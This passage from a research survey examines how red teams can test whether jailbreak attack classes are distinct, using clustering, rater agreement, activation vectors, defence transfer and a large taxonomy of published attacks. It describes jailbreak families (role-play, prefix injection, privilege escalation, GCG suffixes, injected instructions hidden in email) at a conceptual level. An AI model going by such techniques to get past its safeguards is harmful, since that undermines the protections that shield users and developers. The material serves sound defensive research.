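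TRACE similarly prevents a single chance failure from permanently changing its strategy library. It merges lessons that have the same cause and affect the same part of a strategy, and it makes a lasting change only after a lesson has recurred a set number of times.

*JailbreakSkill* (2026) ranks entries instead of removing them. It scores each method by its record on the relevant risk category, adds a bonus for methods it has seldom tried, and tries the highest-scoring method first. Like AutoRedTeamer's memory, this ranking controls which entries the system uses but doesn't reduce the number a person has to read.

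*Peer Pressure* (2026) does prune by score. In its experiments, an attacking model hides vulnerabilities in program code and a defending model looks for them. The system deletes any attack skill that scores below 0.25, then deletes the lowest-scoring remaining skills if the library is still too large. In one run, it kept 23 of the 29 skills the attacker proposed.

The scores behind these deletions are rough because each time the attacker loses a round, every skill in its library receives a loss, including those it didn't use. The defender's skills receive a loss only in rounds where the defender cited them. The paper acknowledges that this pushes the attacker's skills below the threshold faster, regardless of their merit. Pruning also left a narrow library, in which 17 skills belong to a single class of vulnerability that the experiment had fixed in advance.

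*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) has the most demanding admission test. Its attacker tries to get past a guard that enforces rules on an AI agent. The library began with 18 strategies, which a model summarised from confirmed violations. The system runs each candidate strategy on extra training scenarios and rejects it if it relies on tools or permissions that don't exist. To enter as a "production" strategy, a candidate must get past the guard in at least one case where the existing library fails. An "exploration" strategy needs at least one success and must not reduce the total. The system merges strategies with the same meaning. The library grew to 25 strategies.

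The production rule measures what a candidate adds to the library, while AutoDAN-Turbo checks only whether a score rose and whether the description sounds new. A reworded duplicate should usually fail the production rule, because the existing library already succeeds in the same cases. It could still pass by luck, because language models' responses vary and the rule requires only one new success. Repeating both the candidate's attack and the existing library's failed attempts would show whether the difference is real.

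## How to test whether two attack classes are distinct

AgentPolicyForge's production rule tests whether two strategies are distinct by comparing what they achieve, while WildTeaming's threshold compares the wording of their definitions. The two tests can give different results for the same pair.

A red team can use three kinds of test to check whether two attack classes are distinct. Geometric tests check whether the embeddings of the two classes lie apart. Labelling tests check whether people or models working independently put the same prompts in the same class. Functional tests check whether the classes affect a model differently, or whether different defences stop them.

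### The silhouette score

The silhouette score, which the JailExpert researchers used to judge their groups, starts from two distances. For prompt i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other members of its class, and b(i) the average distance to the members of the nearest other class:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A prompt with an average distance of 0.2 from its own class and 0.5 from the nearest other class scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. A score near 0 means the prompt lies on the border between the two classes, and a negative score means it lies closer to the other class. Averaging the scores of all the prompts in two classes gives a score for the pair.

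A low average is a good reason to suspect that the software has split one class in two, but a high average is weaker evidence of two distinct classes, because prompts that are near-copies of each other score well. If 50 prompts share one long template and 50 share another, they form two tight, well-separated clusters even when both templates use the same trick.

### Stability under resampling

If two classes are real, clustering a somewhat different sample of prompts should produce them again. To test this, a red team can draw two random samples, each with 80% of the prompts, cluster them separately, and compare the results for the prompts that appear in both.

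The cluster numbers mean nothing in themselves, so the comparison looks at pairs of prompts. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts the pairs that share a cluster in both results and corrects for the number expected by chance:

ARI = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

The maximum in the ARI formula is the average number of pairs that the two runs put together. Suppose one run divides six prompts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The first run puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together, and the second puts 7 together. Both runs put the same 4 pairs together. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the maximum is (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32.

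One prompt moved, which makes a large difference when there are only six. An ARI of 1 means the two results are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. For two particular classes, the red team can also count how often their members end up in the same cluster over many resamples.

High stability shows that the classes don't depend on which prompts were in the sample, but they may still not be attack mechanisms. For example, an encoder that sorts prompts by topic will produce stable classes that reflect topic rather than mechanism.

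### Sensitivity to the threshold

Threshold-based merging adds another source of instability. Consider three invented definitions:

- A: the model plays a character who has no rules.
- B: the model plays an expert whose job exempts them from the rules.
- C: the user claims that their own job requires the answer.

Suppose the similarity is 0.80 between A and B, 0.78 between B and C, and 0.62 between A and C. At a threshold of 0.75, linking in chains gives one class. Requiring every pair to match gives two: B joins A, its closest match, and C stands alone. The number of classes changes with the threshold as follows:

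| Threshold | Classes if links may chain | Classes if every pair must match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.79 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3 |

If every pair in a class must match, any threshold between 0.62 and 0.80 gives two classes. If a chain of matches is enough, only thresholds between 0.78 and 0.80 do. A count that holds over a wide range is more believable than one that would change if the threshold moved by 0.02, so it makes sense to publish the counts at several thresholds along with the linking rule.

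A threshold test can't settle what to do with B, which really does combine role-play with a professional pretext.

### A clustering method that takes success into account

These tests all use the text of the attacks and ignore the model's responses. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, IBM Research, GEM workshop 2023) presents a clustering method that uses both. The method is meant to find regions of vulnerability, which are groups of similar questions that tend to draw harmful answers from a particular model.

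Two simpler methods can mislead. Clustering all the questions and then picking the clusters with the worst answers can miss a small group of successful attacks inside a large, mostly harmless cluster. Discarding the failed attacks before clustering can make a well-defended region look weak, because it removes the many similar questions that the model handled safely.

Their preferred method, homogeneity-preserving clustering, starts with every question in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest. Before each merge it checks the harmlessness scores of the model's answers, which run from 0 to 1. It refuses the merge if the spread of scores would grow too much:

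increase = (nᵢ + nⱼ) × Var(both) − nᵢ × Var(i) − nⱼ × Var(j)

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the cluster sizes and Var is the variance of the scores. The limit on the increase is 0.01. If two clusters have ten questions each, and every answer scores 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other, the combined variance is 0.01. The increase is then 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the clusters stay separate, however similar the questions are. If the scores were 0.10 and 0.12, the increase would be only 0.002 and the merge could go ahead.

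Kour and colleagues evaluated four methods on five models with the silhouette score and the ARI. They used the ARI to compare the clusters with seven harm labels, such as violence and deception, not to measure stability. The table shows results for two of the five models.

| Method | Silhouette, Falcon | ARI, Falcon | Silhouette, GPT-NeoXT | ARI, GPT-NeoXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster, then filter | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
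| Filter, then cluster | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Combined distance | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Homogeneity-preserving | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The homogeneity-preserving method has the lowest silhouette score on four of the five models and the highest ARI on four. The researchers say its silhouette scores are low because it tends to make many small clusters. They still prefer it because its clusters match the harm labels better and contain attacks with similar results.

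A red team that relied only on the silhouette score would have chosen a different method and reported different regions. The ARI isn't neutral either, since it scores clusters by how well they match hazard labels. Most questions in this dataset are plainly worded requests for something harmful, so the clusters show which subjects a model is weak on but reveal little about jailbreak mechanisms. Kour and colleagues also warn that a different encoder might produce different clusters.

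### Cohen's kappa

A labelling test gives two raters the same prompts and class definitions and has them work separately. The share of prompts on which they agree can be misleading, because raters who both choose a common class most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 prompts into role-play and false authority:

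| | Second rater: role-play | Second rater: false authority |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: role-play | 70 | 10 |
| First rater: false authority | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 prompts, so pₒ = 0.80. Each rater chose role-play for 80% of the prompts and false authority for 20%, so pₑ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38, which most researchers would consider rather poor. It is low because the raters often disagree about false authority. In the table, at least one rater chose it for 30 prompts, but both chose it for only 10.

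Kappa also depends on how common the classes are. If the raters had agreed on 40 prompts in each class and disagreed on 20, the observed agreement would again be 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. A single kappa for a whole taxonomy can hide a pair of classes that raters often confuse, particularly when the taxonomy is as large as the one with 507 leaves. The red team therefore needs to see which classes the raters mix up.

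A high kappa shows that the definitions are clear enough for different raters to apply them the same way, but the distinction may still be unimportant. For example, raters would agree almost perfectly on whether a prompt has more than 100 words, yet that doesn't make long prompts an attack class. The raters also have to be independent. Two copies of one language model may agree because they make the same mistakes.

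### Seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails*

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for thinking about labelling. The team combined earlier lists of jailbreaks into a taxonomy with three levels and seven families, each defined by its mechanism. They then had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spend two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The students' nine tasks ranged from drawing out gender bias to making the model reveal a hidden word.

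The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. The attack succeeded in 185 of them.

| Family | Mechanism | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | False premises, unsafe examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | A role for the model or a fictional setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Emotion, pressure or claimed authority | 250 | 14.4% |
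| Cognitive overload | Distraction, or splitting the request into pieces | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Instructions that compete with the model's rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | A claim of special access or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguising the text of the request | 139 | 9.4% |

When the students used no technique, they succeeded in 6.4% of conversations, so the jailbreaks as a group seem to have helped. But the success rates are poor evidence that the seven families differ from each other, because even the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest families overlap (roughly 13% to 23% and 6% to 15%). The true uncertainty is larger, because each student contributed many conversations and the tasks varied in difficulty. On one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction, 48% of attempts succeeded.

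Success rates can differ more between techniques within a family than between families. Prefix injection, which includes dictating the opening of the model's answer, succeeded 31.1% of the time, while the goal-conflict family it belongs to succeeded 11.9% of the time overall.

The paper's main text doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, and some of the definitions would make agreement difficult. Impersonation includes having the model play an unfiltered AI, privilege escalation includes telling the model that a jailbreak has already freed it, and many prompts do both. Giarrusso and colleagues classify hiding a harmful request inside a harmless task as goal conflict, but note that it overlaps with cognitive overload.

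They tested whether the taxonomy helps a model detect jailbreak attempts. They selected 91 successful conversations, leaving out the tasks about hidden words and system prompts, where the user's intent was harder to judge. GPT-5 read the user's side of each conversation and decided whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attempts it had otherwise missed and missed two it had otherwise caught, a split that chance would rarely produce.

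However, all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The longer instructions may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. Without harmless conversations in the test, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the taxonomy's distinctions.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5 to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. They measured recall, the share of the human labels that GPT-5 also gave.

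| Level of the taxonomy | Recall without the taxonomy | Recall with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Second level | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Third level | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even when given the definitions, GPT-5 identified only about a quarter of the family labels. It could usually tell that something was wrong, but not which class the attack belonged to. This may be partly because GPT-5 was asked to pick out the techniques that were working, while the annotators recorded combinations of techniques. Still, a red team couldn't rely on GPT-5 and human annotators to assign attacks to these seven families in the same way.

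### Do different jailbreaks work the same way inside the model?

Raters could agree perfectly on how to sort attacks into two classes even if both classes exploit the same weakness. One way to check for this is to look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) did this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* for 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open-weight models.

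For each request, they took the activations at the end of the prompt with the jailbreak and subtracted the activations without it. The average difference for one type of jailbreak is its jailbreak vector:

vⱼ = average of (activations with jailbreak j − activations without it)

The individual differences clustered clearly by jailbreak type, so the types were distinct by a geometric test inside the model. On two of the models, types with a similar style also tended to lie near each other, such as two that restrict how the model may write.

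The researchers then tested whether these separate clusters reflected separate mechanisms. They collected only jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the success rate started at 100%. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it answered and counted how many attacks still worked. The table averages the results over all the types tested, including the vector's own type.

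| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about writing style | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GCG | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| Extra tasks as distraction | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Subtracting a vector derived from one attack type blocked nearly all the other types. The most surprising result came from GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an algorithm that adds an unreadable string of characters to a request. Its prompts look nothing like an instruction about writing style, yet its vector completely blocked attacks that use such instructions on three models. Adding the vectors instead made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, far more often than adding a random vector did.

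Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a common component. One possibility is that they all make the prompt look less harmful to the model. The researchers measured a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless questions, and most successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' similarity to it. But the size of the reduction didn't track the success rate. On Qwen 14B, a jailbreak that casts the model as an evil friend worked 97% of the time with only a modest reduction. The researchers therefore don't rule out other mechanisms.

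The shared component may also arise late in the process, since every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing. Subtracting the vector could make the model more likely to refuse, which would stop attacks even if they get past the rules in different ways. The experiment is good evidence that one intervention can stop many types of attack, but weaker evidence that they all exploit the same flaw. The models are also old and fairly small.

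JailExpert groups attacks by semantic drift, an idea that *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* credits to Ball and colleagues. JailExpert uses text embeddings instead of activations so that the method also works on closed models. Ball and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that groups can be clearly separated and still share a mechanism.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion. They built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted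 method was typically below 70% and often worse than random guessing. Only the Ministral model was a consistent exception.

Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. They add that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes can't detect.

The two findings are compatible because Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken prompts with bare requests, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. All jailbreaks could push a model in roughly the same direction, while what makes the push strong enough varies by method. A developer who wants to block attacks might then treat two types as one class, but a red team that wants to predict which prompts will work has to keep them separate.

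### Training a defence on some classes and testing it on others

The most practical functional test is to train a defence on one class and try it on another. If training on role-play stops both new role-play prompts and encoded requests, that defence does not need to treat the two classes separately. If encoded requests still get through, the distinction matters for that defence. The test should be run in both directions. It should also include harmless prompts, because a defence that blocks everything would appear to generalise to every class.

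Several recent experiments vary which attack classes a defence is trained on. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, train a detector repeatedly, leaving out one of five jailbreak classes each time. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts parts of a model's attention mechanism, and compares versions trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG attacks, or all three. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector on attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions, leaving out each of four attack families in turn.

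| Experiment | Training data | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | All classes | 98% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Tested class missing | 92–100% |
| *AttentionSwitch* | All three families | 96.6% |
| *AttentionSwitch* | One family only | 96.4–98.3% |
| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | Tested family missing | 99.98% |

On these figures, the class boundaries make little difference to how well the defences work. The *AttentionSwitch* result is perhaps the most striking, because the version trained on plain requests had no jailbreaks in its training data. It refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, much the same as the version trained on everything, so extra refusals don't explain the result.

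The other two results need more caution. The four families of leakage attack share the same goal, so the detector may have learned to recognise that goal rather than the method. The families are also named after the tools or papers that produced them, so they group attacks by generator rather than by mechanism.

In the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, three of the five classes are similar: claiming administrator access, claiming that the model is a superior version, and simulating a jailbreak. When one of these was left out of the training data, the other two remained. Detection was lowest, at 92%, for ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules and are not similar to any other class in the data. The researchers conclude that more distinct strategies are less likely to be detected. However, the difference is small and the labels are uncertain. People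 labelled only some of the prompts, including ten ethical appeals, and a classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the rest. Some prompts from the omitted class were therefore probably still in the training data under the wrong label.

Other experiments found clearer boundaries. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) divides attacks into those that use a model's gradients to optimise the text, such as GCG, and those that a language model writes, such as PAIR. A detector trained only on GCG could identify another gradient-based attack. The paper concludes that the training data must include attacks from the same group as the one being detected, but not that exact attack. By this test, the two gradient-based attacks belong in one class, at least for this detector.

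Transfer can also depend on which attacks supply the training examples. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trains a defence to recognise the basic operations that attackers combine in a jailbreak. Operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack prepared it well for unfamiliar attacks, while operations from PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. Transfer therefore has to be tested in both directions, since training on class A may protect against class B even if training on B doesn't protect against A, perhaps because A contains B's trick along with several others.

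### When the test measures the dataset instead of the attack

Attack classes often come from different datasets, each with its own formatting, so a defence may fail on an unfamiliar class only because the layout of the prompts is unfamiliar. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows how large this effect can be. He trained classifiers on language model activations, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, and compared ordinary testing with testing on a dataset left out of training.

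He measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary testing and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. On three other models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so a classifier can easily use formatting as a shortcut, especially when a dataset contains only malicious or only harmless prompts.

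Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the whole drop, since removing the ones he had identified barely changed the results. But his experiment shows that a red team can't take a failure on a missing class as proof of a different mechanism. The team would first need to include each class in several datasets or rewrite the prompts into a common format. Detection also depends on the model. One dataset of attacks on AI agents had a detection rate of 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the smallest Qwen model.

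The same paper compares finished guardrails, programs that screen prompts before a model answers them:

| Category | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% |

The first and last rows are good evidence of a functional difference. PromptGuard 2 does much better on extraction attempts than on plain harmful requests, while Llama Guard does much worse. If extraction attempts were simply harder to detect, both guardrails would do worse on them. A developer who installed only one guardrail would therefore leave one category largely unprotected. In the two middle rows, however, both guardrails catch somewhat fewer hidden instructions than jailbreaks, which could just mean that hidden instructions are harder to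 detect.

### When the tests disagree

GCG strings and rules about writing style are worded so differently that any rater could tell them apart, but the activation vector derived from either one blocks the other. They may therefore be one class for a developer who can adjust the model's activations, but they are two for a developer who relies on a text filter, because a filter for unreadable strings won't catch a normal sentence.

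The opposite case, in which two prompts have similar wording but different effects, is easier to overlook. Ball and colleagues included a jailbreak that forbids the model to apologise or use typical words of refusal, along with an inverted version that invites it to do both. Only the first was effective enough for the main experiments, where it worked on 84% of requests to Vicuna 13B. Because the two prompts share most of their vocabulary, a general-purpose encoder would probably place them close together, and an embedding threshold could then merge the attack with its harmless control.

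Two attacks with identical wording can also need different defences. Suppose a user types an instruction to ignore the developer's rules, and an attacker hides the same sentence in an email that an AI agent will read. Training the model to refuse certain requests may stop the typed version, but the email is a different problem. Fomin points out that this kind of attack exploits the agent's inability to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. An encoder that reads only the sentence would give both versions the same embedding, and raters would separate them only if they knew where the text came from.

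The red team's purpose determines which test result should count. If the aim is to choose defences, a functional difference justifies two classes even when the attacks are worded almost identically. If the aim is to publish figures that another laboratory can reproduce, raters must be able to tell the classes apart, so a difference that appears only in activations is little help. Geometric tests need the fewest resources and can run on every pair, so they are probably best used to find suspicious pairs for the other tests.

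### The case for several labels per prompt

All these tests become harder when each prompt has only one label. In 1,364 conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected, the seven families appear 2,296 times, and most of the conversations have more than one label. If a prompt contains both role-play and goal conflict, two raters who must each choose a single family might choose differently. Kappa would count this as a disagreement even though both raters had understood the prompt correctly.

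Raters can give each prompt a separate yes-or-no label for every tactic, such as role-play or persuasion. The red team then calculates inter-rater agreement (kappa) for each tactic. Tactics with vague definitions stand out because their kappas are low. Seven such labels can also describe 127 combinations of one or more tactics, so the red team doesn't have to define a class for each combination.

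Giving prompts multiple labels also makes functional tests cleaner. Suppose a prompt combines role-play with an ethical appeal but is labelled only as role-play. When a researcher leaves ethical appeals out of the training data, this prompt stays in, and the defence is trained on an example of the class that was meant to be excluded. With both labels recorded, the researcher can remove every prompt that contains an ethical appeal.

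The labels still don't show which tactic made the prompt work. The most effective pair in the Sapienza data was prefix injection and a technique that sets a harmless goal beside a harmful one. The pair succeeded in six of 20 conversations. Testing whether both were necessary would require removing one at a time and repeating the attack, as Rahn and colleagues did with the attributes of their categories.

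Raters work faster when they give each prompt a single label than when they must check every tactic. With multiple labels, a loosely defined tactic may also be applied to almost every prompt. GPT-4, for example, found nearly two tactics per prompt in a dataset of mostly plain requests. Single labels also produce shares that add up to 100% and let a benchmark balance its classes, which helps explain why the MLCommons taxonomy puts each prompt in exactly one leaf. A red team can use both approaches, with one main class for counting and a full list of tactics for diagnosis, if it states how raters choose the main class when several fit.

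## A taxonomy of 507 attack types extracted from 932 papers

A red team can also build a taxonomy from published attacks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sort them into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, or lowest-level classes. They then checked which kinds of attack the main public benchmarks test.

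A paper usually names its attacks and explains how they work, so the model has to infer less than GPT-4 did when it identified tactics in users' prompts for WildTeaming. However, a trick common in chat logs may be missing from the taxonomy if nobody has written about it.

### From 6,366 mentions to 507 leaves

The papers date from early 2023 to April 2026. The researchers included only inference-time attacks, which target a finished model through its inputs, and left out attacks on a model's training.

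| Step | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract attacks from the papers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,366 mentions in 863 papers |
| Merge different names for the same attack | Software, with more than 50 clusters of names that people compiled | 2,521 attack groups |
| Write the leaves and arrange them in a hierarchy | The researchers | 507 leaves |
| Assign each group to a leaf | Gemini (95.2%) and text matching (4.8%) | 2,360 groups in 401 leaves |
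| Review the groups without a leaf | The researchers | 161 groups dropped |

For each attack in a paper, Gemini wrote a name, a description and an example, and recorded whether the paper presented the attack as new. It was instructed to skip defences, measurement tools and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks". It found no inference-time attacks in 69 of the 932 papers.

The merging step needed human judgment because similar names can refer to different things. For example, the researchers wrote a rule to prevent merging the specific algorithm GCG into the broad term "gradient-based".

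The software first compared each group's name with the names of the leaves, which settled only 4.8% of cases. For the rest, Gemini received the attack's name and description and a list of all the leaves, and chose the leaf closest in mechanism. It could also label the item as not an attack or as fitting no leaf.

The total of 507 reflects how finely the researchers chose to divide the attacks, because Gemini could not create new leaves. The researchers had 505 leaves when Gemini did the classification and added two afterwards. In WildTeaming, by contrast, GPT-4 could propose any number of new tactics.

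Of the taxonomy's 507 leaves, 106 contain no attack from the corpus. The researchers wrote these from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about what an attacker could do, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. Empty leaves can remind a red team to test attacks that are missing from the papers. But only 401 leaves contain attacks from the papers, so citing 507 as the number of published attack types overstates it by about a quarter.

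### Where the papers came from

The 932 papers come from a public database run by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models. Iyer and colleagues note that the database has no published inclusion criteria. According to Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, a person reviews and approves each entry, but the page still doesn't list any criteria. The 985 current entries include a study of how to reduce needless refusals and a benchmark for removing personal details from scanned documents, neither of which is mainly about attacks on language models.

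To see how representative the database is, Iyer and colleagues compared it with the references in a separate survey of attacks on AI agents. The survey cites 26 attack papers that appear to fall within the database's scope, and only eight of them are in the database. The techniques in the other 18 are all in the taxonomy, though, because papers in the database cite them. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers techniques more completely than the database covers papers, but it comes from only one survey.

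The missing papers matter more for claims about how much research each kind of attack receives. Iyer and colleagues argue that any bias in the database would strengthen their finding that some areas are neglected, because well-studied areas are probably over-represented. This argument assumes they know the direction of the bias. If the database tends to miss papers on attacks on agents, as the comparison suggests, those attacks would look more neglected than they are.

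### How accurate is the sorting?

The researchers checked the classification at three levels of detail, the finest of which is the leaf. They also placed each leaf in one of the 24 cells of a matrix whose rows are four attack targets and whose columns are six techniques.

| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts Gemini's leaf | 200 attacks | 92.0% |
| Two reviewers settle on the same leaf | 115 attacks | 70.4% |
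| Two reviewers settle on the same cell | 115 attacks | 86.1% |
| A second model chooses the same leaf | 200 attacks | 63.0% |
| A second model chooses the same cell | 200 attacks | 80.5% |
| A second model chooses the same row | 200 attacks | 94.5% |
| Gemini extracts an attack that a paper describes | 85 attacks | 89.4% |

The 92.0% figure depends on how strict the reviewer was. A second reviewer accepted only 72% of the classifications. In 29 of the 34 cases where the two chose different leaves, one accepted Gemini's choice and the other proposed a more specific leaf in the same branch. The taxonomy evidently contains broad leaves that overlap with narrower ones, so an attack can fit both.

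At leaf level, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.70. This is almost the same as the raw agreement because two people choosing among 507 leaves would rarely agree by chance. The reviewers worked separately, but both seem to have started from Gemini's answer, which they could accept or replace. Two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree than two people who each search through 507 leaves.

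The second model, Claude Opus 4.6, did choose its own leaves, using the same instructions as Gemini. It agreed with Gemini on 63.0% of them. Agreement on cells was higher, at 80.5%, because many disagreements were between leaves in the same cell. The most common disagreement between cells was over whether an attack worked by persuasion or obfuscation.

The 94.5% agreement on rows is less impressive than it looks because about three-quarters of the leaves belong to one row, so two models would often pick the same row by chance. The paper gives no kappa for this comparison.

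The last check in the table concerns extraction, the step before classification. A reviewer read 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had extracted 76 of these (89%) and invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser-known attacks, some described in the same paragraph and at the same length as famous ones it found. With only 85 attacks, the true extraction rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 94%, and the range would be wider if it accounted for the attacks coming from just 13 papers.

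### What a sample of 200 can establish

A sample of 200 is large enough to estimate the overall accuracy, which was 92.0% with a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 95.0%. If the first reviewer's standard is right, Gemini made relatively few mistakes, and in most of them it still placed the item in the correct branch. Two of the 16 mistakes put an attack in the wrong category, and another two involved items that weren't attacks.

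The sample says much less about the separate categories. The researchers deliberately took more from the small categories than their share of the data, but the numbers are still low:

| Category | Leaves | Attack groups | Classifications checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 316 | 1,350 | 100 |
| Attack generation | 77 | 492 | 35 |
| Prompt injection | 47 | 267 | 25 |
| Information disclosure | 35 | 84 | 15 |
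| Service disruption | 26 | 103 | 15 |
| Decoding manipulation | 6 | 62 | 10 |

Gemini was right on 11 of the 15 information disclosure attacks (73.3%), though its true accuracy in that category could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. It was right on all ten attacks in decoding manipulation, which covers interference with how a model generates its text, but with a true accuracy of only 75% it would still get all ten right about one time in 18.

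The sample is too small to measure the accuracy of individual leaves. Even if every sampled attack had come from a different leaf, 201 of the 401 leaves with attacks would have gone unchecked, and the other 200 would have had one check each. Checking more attacks would not be enough alone, because the leaves with attacks hold an average of about six groups, and many have too few to measure their accuracy. The other 106 leaves contain no attacks to check.

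The accuracy figure also doesn't measure whether the leaves are distinct. If the taxonomy had two leaves for the same trick, a reviewer could accept either one as correct. Finding such pairs would require directly comparing neighbouring leaves.

### One attack under 29 names

GCG appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259. Counting each name as a separate method would turn these two methods into 40, and searching only for a method's usual name would miss some of the papers that use it.

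The merging step dealt with these cases, but it relied on people recognising the variants, which is easiest for famous attacks. A lesser-known attack that two papers name differently could still be counted as two of the 2,521 groups, so that number is an uncertain guide to how many different attacks exist. Iyer and colleagues consider the number of leaves a closer approximation.

The taxonomy also separates methods of generating attacks from the attacks they produce. GCG is in the attack generation category, while "adversarial suffix", the kind of text it produces, is a separate group. But the matrix has only one cell for each leaf, so every generator must also be assigned a mechanism. PAIR, for example, is classified as persuasion whatever kind of prompt it produces.

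### Sixty catch-all leaves

Iyer and colleagues call 60 of the leaves catch-alls because each contains at least ten different techniques. The largest holds 126 attacks that alter an image to mislead a model. The table shows the six catch-alls with the most attacks that papers presented as new, and the subdivisions the researchers recommend.

| Leaf | Attacks | Recommended subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
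| Altered images | 126 | Gradient-based, diffusion, adversarial patch, typography |
| GCG | 67 | Token-level, attention-aware, multi-coordinate, checkpoint-based |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 57 | PAIR-style, feedback-driven, prompt tuning, genetic |
| Attack generation by reinforcement learning | 56 | PPO-based, reward-model, RLHF-based, multi-turn |
| Activation steering | 30 | Representation engineering, patching, directed optimisation, latent steering |
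| Evolutionary generation by a language model | 25 | Genetic, mutation-based, crossover, tournament selection |

These six leaves contain 361 attacks. If each of the other 54 catch-all leaves contains at least ten, the 60 together hold at least 901 of the 2,360 groups, or 38%. A red team that tested one attack from every leaf would therefore leave much of the literature almost untested.

Splitting the catch-alls would add detail, but the recommended subdivisions overlap. "Genetic" appears under two different leaves. Mutation, crossover and tournament selection are normally steps in a single genetic algorithm, so one attack could belong to all four subdivisions of evolutionary generation. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that often learns from a reward model, and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) commonly uses both. Reviewers would probably agree on these finer leaves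 even less often than on the current ones.

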